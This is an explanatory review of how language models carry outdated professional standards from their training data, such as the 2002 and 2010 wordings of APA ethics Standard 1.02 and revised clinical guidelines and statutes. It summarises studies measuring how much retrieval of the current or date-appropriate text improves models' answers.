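# Retrieving current professional guidelines when a language model has learned older ones

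## Superseded standards in training text and the argument for retrieval

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on a large body of writing, much of it years or decades old. That writing includes treatment guidelines, statutes and codes of professional ethics, along with the textbooks, court opinions and exam questions that repeat them. Professions revise these standards and sometimes reverse them, so a model can give a doctor or a psychologist an answer that was correct under an edition the issuer has since withdrawn. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt, the input the model responds to.

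### How a model comes to hold a norm

During training, software runs a passage through the model, compares the predictions with the actual words, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those words slightly more probable. What the model can later state with nothing supplied in the prompt is called its parametric knowledge, or memory. The model learns a professional rule as it learns other facts, through repetition across many documents. It has no file containing the rule that a developer could open and update.

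Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that professions carry their ethics more in discourse, including guidelines and debates over cases, than in formal rules. They argue that this may explain how models pick up a version of professional ethics during pre-training, the first broad stage of training, but they do not measure it. They also describe professions' ethical frameworks as historically contingent and never fixed. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) provide more direct evidence for medicine. In *Position*, they surveyed the training data of recent medical models and found that most of the training used text such as publications and clinical guidelines, usually starting from a general model trained mainly on the web.

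This procedure doesn't delete the old edition when a new one appears, or tie a claim firmly to its date. A textbook from 2006 states the rule of 2006 in the present tense. Even official printings are poor guides to when a rule took effect. When the American Psychological Association printed its 2002 ethics code in its journal, it put the effective date (June 2003) in a note two pages before the rule used as the main example below. The foot of the rule's own page gives only the journal's date, December 2002. In the 2017 pamphlet, the foot of the corresponding page reads "Effective January 1, 2017", although that rule's wording took effect in 2010. A model may still learn roughly which version belongs to which period, but only from clues like these.

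Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model's knowledge of a guideline can be out of date because the new edition came after the cutoff, or because the new edition is in the training data but older text outweighs it. The next section covers measurements of how often each happens.

### What replaces what

Clinical guidelines are recommendations on diagnosis and treatment issued by specialist societies, government bodies and the World Health Organization. These organizations usually rely on panels that review the published studies and change their advice when the evidence changes or they interpret it differently. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended routine mammograms every two years from age 50, and in 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40.

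A legislature may repeal a statute outright, but often it strikes some words and inserts others, so no single act contains all of the law in force. A statute binds only within its jurisdiction and may take effect long after it passes. Professional associations write codes of ethics and enforce them against their own members. Licensing boards can adopt the same code and apply it to everyone they license.

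The newest version of a professional standard may not yet be in force. APTA (2025), the professional body of American physical therapists, adopted a new code in July 2025 that merges two older documents, one for therapists and one for their assistants. The code took effect more than five months later, on 1 January 2026, and applies to conduct from that date on. Here, "norm in force" means the version that governs a given case, which depends on the issuer, the jurisdiction and the date. A superseded norm is one that its issuer has replaced or withdrawn.

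The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research on human beings, has also changed. The association first adopted it in 1964 and replaced the 2013 version in October 2024. The new version uses "participants" instead of "subjects" in both the title and the body, and it calls on everyone involved in medical research to uphold principles that earlier versions addressed mainly to physicians. The 2013 version had been current for eleven years, long enough for many protocols, consent forms and lectures to repeat its vocabulary.

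### Standard 1.02 in two wordings

Standard 1.02 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code covers conflicts between a psychologist's ethical duties and the law. The 1992 version required psychologists to make known their commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict, but it contained no instructions for what to do if they failed.

The next version, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002), filled that gap. Standard 1.02 still required psychologists to declare their commitment to the code and take steps to resolve the conflict, but it let them follow the law, a regulation or another "governing legal authority" if those steps failed. This was the first time the code explicitly let psychologists follow the law over their ethical obligations, according to *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations,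 and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), an investigation by outside lawyers for an APA committee. The association understood "governing legal authority" to include a military order from a superior.

The drafters were thinking of clinicians who received subpoenas for treatment records, often in child custody cases, and feared being held in contempt of court if they protected a patient's confidence. They were also thinking of military and prison psychologists who were ordered to disclose records. The new language dates from October 2000, before the attacks of September 2001, and Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that anyone wrote it with interrogations in mind. But they concluded that it helped create a loophole that psychologists could later use to escape sanction for following orders. Critics had accused psychologists involved in abusive interrogations of detainees of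 doing this.

In February 2010 the association's council amended the standard, with effect from 1 June. The aim, according to *Amending the Ethics Code* (2011), a repost of the association's announcement, was to resolve "any potential ambiguity in the original language". Under the current wording, in *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists must clarify the nature of the conflict, make known their commitment to the code, and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict "consistent with the General Principles ...". The standard no longer includes the permission to follow the law, and a new last sentence bars any use of it "to justify or defend violating human rights".

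Suppose a superior orders a military psychologist to advise interrogators on keeping a detainee awake for a week. Assume that domestic law allows the order and that the treatment violates the detainee's human rights. The psychologist objects, cites the code, and asks the superior to withdraw the order, but the superior refuses. The 2002 wording of Standard 1.02 excuses compliance at this point because the psychologist has taken the required steps, while the 2010 wording does not.

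The first verdict is open to dispute because the introduction to the 2002 code grants the same permission with a qualification, "in keeping with basic principles of human rights", that Standard 1.02 lacked. Someone who read beyond Standard 1.02 could use this qualification to argue that the permission did not cover the order, although the enforceable rules are in the standards. The second verdict now also has support from another provision, Standard 3.04(b), which since January 2017 has forbidden psychologists to take part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading behavior.

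The date of the order also matters because APA judges a complaint by the version in force when the conduct occurred. An order from 2009 still falls under the 2002 wording, while one from 2012 falls under the amended wording.

The difference between the two wordings is less clear-cut for a subpoena for therapy records. The 2002 text clearly permits the psychologist to comply once other steps have failed. The amended text removes that permission but doesn't replace it with a prohibition, and handing over records under a subpoena doesn't ordinarily violate human rights. The right answer changes from "the standard lets you follow the law" to a less definite one about taking reasonable steps consistent with the rest of the code.

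APA may also reassign the number 1.02. *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), its draft of an entirely new code, gives that number to a standard on professional development. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the program for APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* included a session on the current draft. If APA keeps that numbering, "Standard 1.02" will refer to two unrelated rules in the training text of future models.

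### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged. Developers could instead try to correct the model's memory, but Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews the options and finds drawbacks in each. Continual training is expensive. Knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change a single fact, can unintentionally change other facts, and someone must first identify what needs editing.

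Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave the method its name in 2020, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and trained the two to work together. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

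The first factor is the weight the search component gives a passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. Lewis and colleagues also replaced an index made from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia with one made from a 2018 copy, and the system's answers about who led which country changed without retraining. The ability to update answers this way is much of the method's appeal for anyone whose rules keep changing.

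Many later systems skip the joint training and paste the passages into the prompt of a finished model. The steps are these:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. In the 2002 ethics code the human-rights rider and Standard 1.02 stand a page apart, so they may well end up in different passages.
2. A second model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, such that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The index stores the vectors, and it can store labels such as issuer and effective date beside them.
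3. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector as well and picks out the passages whose vectors lie closest. Some systems combine this with an ordinary keyword search.
4. The software inserts the best few passages into the prompt, together with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages.
5. The model writes its answer. Its memory is the same as before, and both the memory and the inserted text can influence what it writes.

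### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers classify disagreements between sources by where the two claims are found. Augenstein uses "intra-memory conflict" for contradictory representations of a fact in the training data, which can leave a model uncertain and unstable. For example, a model that has learned both wordings of Standard 1.02 might be asked about the sleep-deprivation order with no document supplied. It might then excuse the psychologist or condemn her depending on how the question is worded.

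A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between the text in the prompt and the model's memory. Here, the model has mainly learned the 2002 permission, and the search supplies the 2010 wording. Retrieval is meant to create this conflict whenever the model's memory is out of date.

An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between texts in the same prompt, as when the search returns both the 2002 printing and the 2017 pamphlet. A single document can also cause one. The official notice, *2010 Amendments to the 2002 Ethical Principles of Psychologists* (2010), includes a marked copy that crosses out the deleted words and underlines the new ones. Language models usually receive documents as plain text, and converting the marked copy to plain text removes the crossing-out. The old permission to follow the law then appears directly before the new sentence on human rights, as if both were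 in force.

Augenstein also distinguishes temporal facts, which change over time, from disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. The wording of Standard 1.02 is a temporal fact because it changed on a known date. Whether a psychologist ought to obey the order is disputable, and a retrieved code can inform the answer but not settle it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for retrieving professional standards rests on five premises:

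1. A model's memory may be stale, and the current text supplies what is missing.
2. Search finds the norm in force.
3. The model follows that text where its memory disagrees.
4. The model applies all of the text.
5. The text deserves to be followed.

If all five hold, supplying the current text yields answers that meet the current standard, as they should. The middle three form a chain. If each held in nine out of ten cases where the one before it held, all three would hold in about 73 cases out of 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

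The fourth premise is easy to overlook beside the third. The 2010 amendment both added a limit and removed a permission. A model might apply the new limit and correctly refuse to excuse the interrogation order, yet still rely on the old text and tell a psychologist with a subpoena that Standard 1.02 lets her follow the law once other steps have failed.

The fifth premise concerns the norm itself, and neither better search nor a better model can guarantee that it holds. In 2005, a perfect retrieval system asked about Standard 1.02 would have returned the 2002 wording.

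## What models answer from memory and what changes when they are given the current text

The opening premise is that a model's memory may be out of date and that the current text supplies what is missing. Researchers test the first claim closed-book, meaning the model answers with no document in its prompt. They test the second by adding the current guideline to the prompt and comparing the answers.

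### How an answer goes stale

A psychologist who asks a model about Standard 1.02 might get the 2002 wording for three reasons. The model's training data may end before the 2010 amendment. The older wording may be more common in that data than the amended one. Or the model may have learned both wordings, which is called an intra-memory conflict, and the phrasing of the question determines which one it produces.

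Each cause should produce a different pattern in test results. If only the cutoff mattered, accuracy would hold steady for guidelines issued before it and fall sharply for those issued after. If older text outweighs newer text, accuracy should decline gradually as guidelines get newer, because a recent revision has had less time to spread through articles and websites. If the wording of the question determines which version a model gives, its answers should conflict when the year in the question changes.

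The cause also affects how much retrieval can add. A model that wasn't trained on a revision can't state it reliably without retrieval, however capable it is. If the revision is in the training data, a better model might get it right unaided.

### Reversed medical verdicts

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built their test from reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that pools the existing research on a medical question and often updates its reviews as new trials appear. They used a language model to turn 16,501 review abstracts into questions, each with the verdict "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For 512 questions, a later review had changed the verdict. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 by hand, and eight models then answered them from memory, without retrieved text.

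The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, and six of the eight agreed better with the outdated verdicts than with the latest ones. These figures are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they seem, because a model guessing at random among three verdicts would also give the outdated one a third of the time. The most common outdated verdict was "not enough information", so a model that was only being cautious would also appear outdated.

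One question was whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review in its explanation, although Cochrane's 2023 update had found the evidence insufficient. When Vladika and colleagues read many of the wrong answers, outdated references were the most common explanation for the errors.

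They also looked for a cause by searching the public training data of OLMo 2 for the title of every review. Titles of older reviews tend to appear more often. Accuracy on the full set of questions also tends to be higher for older reviews, and average scores for every year after 2016 are lower than for any year before. The models' training cutoffs, around 2023, could explain a drop at the very end but not a decline that began years earlier. These results fit the idea that older text outweighs newer text, but they show only a correlation, and the questions from newer reviews may be harder.

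### How much the cutoff explains

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, suggests that accuracy depends on the training cutoff instead. It tested models on 363 machine-generated multiple-choice questions about advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guidelines. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before June 2023, did much worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%.

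The study attributes the difference to more recent training data, not to model size alone. But the models with later cutoffs were also better in general, and the newer LLaMA has more than five times as many parameters as the older one. COVID-19 may also be an unusual subject, because people wrote so much about it that a model trained after mid-2023 would have seen plenty of text on the new advice.

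In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 721 real differences between older and newer versions of clinical guidelines, with the newer versions dating from 2008 to 2026. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question whose options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". By contrast, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, simulated guideline changes to test seven models.

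GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and either of the plausible wrong answers 3%. A model that didn't know the answer would have spread its errors more evenly, so the old recommendations are probably in its memory. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, and Guan and colleagues found no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs.

The two medical studies therefore disagree about the shape of the decline, perhaps partly because of how they made their questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that questions written by a language model can produce very different patterns over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. Both medical studies used generated questions, so we can't determine from either curve how much the cutoff matters.

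Guan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models store both versions and choose between them erratically. They took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked models whether they agreed with a statement "according to the most recent guideline on or before" a given year, which they varied from 2000 to 2026. A model answering correctly would accept the old statement until the year of the update and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this for fewer than 4% of the guidelines. For 78%, its answers followed no coherent pattern across the years. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, accepted both the old and the new statement in every year for more than half of the guidelines.

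This is a problem for anyone who needs a norm that applied in the past. Putting "as of 2009" in a question about Standard 1.02 may not be enough to get the 2002 wording from a model's memory. When Guan and colleagues asked for the recommendation in a named older guideline, models were about a quarter to a half as accurate as on current guidance.

### An Indian statute amended in 2018

One test uses a revision of Indian contract law that is years older than the models. When one party breaks a contract, a court can order that party to carry it out, a remedy called specific performance. Indian courts had discretion over whether to grant it until the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act 2018 made it the general rule, with exceptions.

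John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three assistants on 60 short contract disputes in early 2026. Fifty concerned long-established doctrine and ten concerned specific relief and the 2018 amendments. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got 46 of the 50 established cases right but only 7 of the 10 amendment cases. Perplexity got 40 and 6 right, and Meta AI got 36 and 5.

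John and colleagues suggest that decades of judgments under the old rule outweigh the newer statute in the models' output, an effect they call "precedent overfitting". They acknowledge that they couldn't observe the cause, because they used the consumer versions of the assistants and couldn't see the training data or weights. Other explanations are possible. Each assistant got only one more case right in the damages and enforcement category, which the amendment doesn't touch, than in the amendment category. With ten cases in each, that difference could easily be chance.

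Some errors were unrelated to the old rule. One case involved a buyer who hired someone else to complete a transaction and then sued the seller for the cost. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice before a buyer can do this. Perplexity gave a seven-day period, which appears in neither version of the law. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so its mistakes are not evidence about memory alone.

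The audit is more convincing as evidence that wrong answers came without any warning. The assistants had to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a rating of at least 9 in 19 of the 60 cases. The prompt may have encouraged this confidence by asking for a definitive verdict from a "Senior Jurist". Still, someone reading those answers would have had little reason to check whether the law had changed.

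### The hepatitis B study

A test of what the current text adds works best when the model can't have seen that text in training. On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guidelines on chronic hepatitis B. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, questioned GPT-4 on 3 and 4 April, only days later. They had written five patient vignettes, each on a point where the two guidelines disagree:

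| Patient | 2015 guidelines | 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14, significant liver scarring, no cirrhosis | Treatment on this ground only for adults with cirrhosis | Treat |
| Man of 36, viral load of 3,000 IU/mL, raised liver enzyme | Threshold of 20,000 IU/mL not met | Threshold of 2,000 IU/mL met: treat |
| Pregnant woman of 27, no access to tests of viral load or infectivity | No recommendation for this setting | Consider a preventive antiviral |
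| Man of 46, osteoporosis and impaired kidneys | Entecavir, or a lower dose of tenofovir | Entecavir or tenofovir alafenamide |
| Woman of 52, no laboratory test of viral load available | Rapid on-site tests listed only as a research gap | Rapid on-site tests are an alternative |

The 36-year-old man's viral load, the amount of virus in his blood, is well below the 2015 threshold of 20,000 but above the 2024 threshold of 2,000. His level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, is above normal, so he now meets both parts of the criterion. A model that relies on the 2015 threshold from memory would not recommend treatment on this ground, while a model given the 2024 threshold in its prompt only has to compare his viral load with it.

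For each vignette, the researchers asked GPT-4 what the WHO guidelines recommended, first without the document and then with the complete 2024 guidelines attached as a PDF. Seven physicians judged whether each answer was consistent with the 2024 guidelines. The share of positive judgments rose from 51% (18 of 35) without the PDF to 91% (32 of 35) with it. With the PDF attached, the answer about the 36-year-old man received the highest possible rating on every measure, including clarity and completeness.

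GPT-4's score of 51% is odd, because it had almost certainly never seen the recommendations. Siepmann and colleagues describe its unaided answers as mostly following the 2015 guidelines, and the physicians agreed with one another only moderately. The choice of cases may also have raised GPT-4's score. Four of the five revisions extend treatment or testing to more people, so a model that tends to answer yes would often match the new text by chance. None of the five withdraws a permission, as the 2010 amendment to Standard 1.02 did.

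The study is small and covers one disease, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The researchers asked both versions of each question in the same chat session, so the earlier answer could have influenced the later one. The most important limit for retrieval is that they attached the right document themselves, so GPT-4 never had to find the 2024 guidelines among other documents or distinguish them from the 2015 version.

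### The same models with and without a German guideline

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) included a search step in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, but it covered only one document, the German guideline on oral cancer. They split the guideline into passages and gave five models the five passages that best matched each of 50 questions. The same models also answered without the passages. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored accuracy from 1 to 5 without being told which answers had used the guideline. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning invented specifics or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

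| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with passages | Gain | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 28% → 4% |

The pooled gain was 0.64 points, and the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%. For DeepSeek and GPT-5, the gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance, perhaps partly because they started close to the top of the scale. On 25 further questions about the same guideline, both improved significantly, GPT-5 by 0.64 points and DeepSeek by 1.24.

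Three surgeons also rated the answers and found almost the same pooled gain. But 98.5% of the time they could tell which answers had used the guideline, so their ratings weren't blind in practice. Vollmer and colleagues validated the automated judge against the same surgeons, so it has a related weakness. The fall in hallucinations is harder to dismiss because it was large in every model and remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length.

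The main limitation of this benchmark for studying stale norms is that the guideline dates from March 2021, while the models are from 2025. Most of the 50 questions asked for specific facts, or for the grade and strength of a recommendation. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether retrieval helps a model with details it has learned poorly, and is weaker evidence of what happens when a new rule replaces one it has learned well.

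### What remains for strong models

Other studies also find large gains in weaker models. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on two German guidelines about strokes and narrowed neck arteries. Retrieval raised its share of correct answers from 20% to 58%. Vladika and colleagues added a single abstract from PubMed, a database of medical publications, to the prompts for their reversed verdicts. The smallest of five models gained 16 points and the largest gained 3, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. Even with the abstract, the best score was only 42.

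But a weak model doesn't always benefit from retrieval. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on staging real cancer cases, which means classifying how far the disease has spread. Basic retrieval raised its accuracy only from 57.6% to 59.6%, and the share of cases in which both the answer and the reasoning were right fell from 50.7% to 47.2%. Even with the right passage, the model still has to apply several staging criteria to the patient.

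Even strong models sometimes answer from outdated guidelines. GPT-5 chose the outdated option for about one in seven of the guideline changes that Guan and colleagues collected. Huang and colleagues found a further hint in an older lung cancer guideline test whose answer key is now largely out of date. With no guideline supplied, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched that key on 82% and 85% of the questions. The questions may have pointed toward the old answers, but these scores don't suggest that capable models no longer rely on the old guidance.

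The same answer key can hide an improvement. After Huang and colleagues trained their small model on current cancer guidelines, its score fell from 33% to 23% on the old lung cancer questions but rose from 45% to 58% on lung cancer cases with up-to-date answers.

Whether retrieval corrects a strong model's outdated answers depends on the setup. When GPT-5 had to search for guidelines with tools, its accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools and fell to 76.6% with another. Vollmer and colleagues expect retrieval to improve accuracy less as models get better, and they think its lasting benefit is that readers can trace each recommendation to a particular version of a guideline. A shrinking accuracy gain is plausible for guidelines that have been in the training data for years, but not for revisions published after a model's training data ended, because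 the model can't have learned them.

Neither the hepatitis B study nor the oral cancer benchmark measures how much a current frontier model gains from a guideline issued after its cutoff. The hepatitis B study used a new guideline with a model that is now old, and the oral cancer benchmark used newer models with an old guideline. The gain is probably large on the points that changed, where the model's memory is of little use. But the model is unlikely to apply every change correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that even with the updated guidance in the prompt, the strongest model tested fully applied only 77.9% of revisions.

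## Finding the version of a guideline that applies

In the hepatitis B and oral cancer studies, the researchers chose the guideline given to the models, so the models couldn't receive the wrong edition. A hospital or an ethics committee often keeps old editions alongside new ones because it also has to handle past cases. The second premise is that search retrieves the guideline currently in force from such a collection.

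### Two versions, nearly the same score

Most retrieval systems compare a question with a passage by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. A score of 1 means they point the same way. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the problem, and all the values here are invented. Suppose a doctor asks at what viral load to treat chronic hepatitis B, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The first number stands for hepatitis B, the second for treatment thresholds, and the third for everything else, including the particular figure in the text.

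| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 guideline: treat above 20,000 IU/mL | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.985 |
| 2024 guideline: treat above 2,000 IU/mL | (0.7, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.970 |
| 2024 guideline: whom to test for hepatitis B | (0.7, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.623 |

The search easily rejects the passage on testing. But the scores of the passages giving the two thresholds are only 0.015 apart, and the superseded one ranks first only because of how the vectors happen to represent the two figures. If the system passes on only the best match, the model gets the wrong threshold. If it passes on the best two, the model gets both thresholds, which creates an inter-context conflict. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) makes the same point with a policy whose deadline changes from 30 days to 60.

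Naming the version in the question may not help. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the documentation of PyTorch, a software library. Version 2.1 added a setting that version 2.0 lacked. For a question about the setting's default value in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven. The later pages describe the setting, so they resemble the question more than the 2.0 page does, but only the 2.0 page would have shown that the setting didn't exist yet.

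When a guideline drops a rule, a search can return the old version instead of the current one. Suppose a psychologist asks whether the ethics code lets her follow the law over her ethical duties. Her question uses the language of the 2002 rule that permitted this. The amended Standard 1.02 no longer contains that language, so her question will probably match the old text better than the current one.

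### How often outdated text comes back

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured the problem on Wikipedia. They compared monthly copies from 2024 to find facts that had changed, built a search engine over the old and new versions of each article, and tested it on 10,000 questions about the current facts.

With ordinary keyword ranking, the top five results included the current document for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ouyang and colleagues then ranked older documents lower. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current document to 70%. Two embedding models, which produce the vectors, did no better at separating old documents from new. The model that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

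One outdated passage reduces accuracy much more than several irrelevant ones. When Llama 3.1 70B received the current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and otherwise said that it didn't know. Adding one outdated passage changed those figures to 81% and 15%. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers fell from 77% to 54% and wrong ones rose from 4% to 20%. The models made these errors even though the prompts included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

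A search that finds only the old guideline can be worse for a reader than one that finds nothing. The models tended to give confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated text, but more often admitted uncertainty when it returned neither version.

These models are now old, and newer ones probably perform better. Ouyang and colleagues also note that their outdated documents are earlier versions of the same article, so the old and new versions are more alike than old and new pages on the open web. This limitation matters less for professional codes, since successive editions usually repeat most of their wording.

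The medical evidence is weaker. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models six standard consumer questions about medicines on the Australian market. The models answered from five research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. In one condition, the abstracts were the top results of a search that weighed similarity, variety and date. In two others, they were the abstracts that an automatic classifier rated as contradicting the rest most or least. The researchers scored each answer mainly by how closely it matched the official patient leaflet.

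They report that contradictory abstracts lowered the overlap in single words by 18.2% on average, but the average drop calculated from their scores for each model is about 13%. The least contradictory abstracts also lowered it, by about 9%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from using less relevant abstracts, and contradiction might explain the small remainder. The study suggests that contradictory findings are common in medical search results, but it provides little evidence about superseded guidelines, because an older abstract that disagrees with a newer one isn't necessarily out of date.

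### The newest text and the text in force

Ranking older documents lower makes sense when every question is about the present, but questions about professional norms can also concern past conduct, and sometimes the newest text doesn't apply to anyone yet. From July to December 2025, the newest code for American physical therapists was not due to take effect until January 2026. A search for the latest document on Standard 1.02 could return the APA's 2024 draft, which isn't in force.

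In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested language models on German law for two opposite errors. They call the use of a superseded rule after an amendment "post-cutoff staleness", and the preference for a newer rule where an older one governs "recency bias". They also describe an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. Language models ranked the passages higher when the dates were recent.

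Prior and colleagues had a language model write 697 questions from successive versions of six German statutes, including the civil code, the income tax act and the code of criminal procedure. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked them and kept 312. Of these, 115 depend on amendments from after November 2024, by which time the training data of both tested models had ended. Answering another 113 requires an older version of one provision, and answering the remaining 84 requires several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

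One question from the first group concerns a tenant who receives notice on 10 February 2025. He objects by email ten days later, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. The landlord would have been right in 2024, but since 1 January 2025 the civil code has required only "text form". An email satisfies this requirement, so the objection is valid.

In a question from the second group, the older law applies instead. In March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order would be lawful today, but the exception for traffic offenses took effect only on 24 August 2017, so the officer needed the judge's approval. The question doesn't specify which version of the law to use, so the model has to infer it from the date of the stop.

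The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two methods of retrieval from a collection of dated statutes. In both retrieval methods, software read the date in the question and removed every version not in force on that date. One method then searched by vector similarity, and the other had the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The table below gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct legal outcome. The last column shows the results for vector search, and the table-of-contents method did about as well.

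| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24 | 63 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2, one older provision | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one older provision | 35 | 64 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 74 |
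| DeepSeek V3.2, one older provision | 37 | 40 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 39 |

The scores from memory are worse than they look, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. GPT-5.1 got 40% of the questions on recent amendments right, and none of its answers to them received full marks for legal reasoning. A language model graded the answers, and its grades closely agreed with a legal expert's on a sample.

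Part of the gap may come from the prompt, though. It told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient. In the memory condition, which provided no texts, Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision. With date-filtered search, it declined at most one.

Web search helped the Claude models a great deal and the others very little. With web search, scores were 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. In the other conditions the difference was small and could be due to chance. Prior and colleagues suspect that web search favors newer pages and so returns the current statute for an old case. They didn't report which pages the searches returned, so the cause could instead be that old versions of a statute are harder to find online. They found no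 clear recency bias in the models themselves.

Many errors remained even with the date filter. The grader also scored whether an answer applied the right version of the provisions it relied on. GPT-5.2 with date-filtered vector search got full marks on 56% of the questions about one older provision. The filter removes versions from the wrong period, but the search can still return the wrong provision.

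### When current law gives the wrong answer

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a Thai benchmark, shows what happens when a model gets the right provision in the wrong version. To see how often this could happen, it first examined 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that 51% cite law that has since changed. For the Supreme Court, the figure is 67%.

In one of its cases, from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the 1999 version of the law, then in force, did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the 1999 text reached the same decision as the court, but with the current text it awarded the sister the money.

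Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,670 cases with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave each model the provisions the court had relied on, once in the version in force on the decision date and once in the current version. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's rubric.

Where the law had not changed, the scores were practically the same. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the provision had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed, because a collection of current law contains no replacement for a repealed section. Among the amended cases, the average did not fall in the 331 where only the wording had changed, but it fell by 0.45 points in the 428 where the rule itself had changed.

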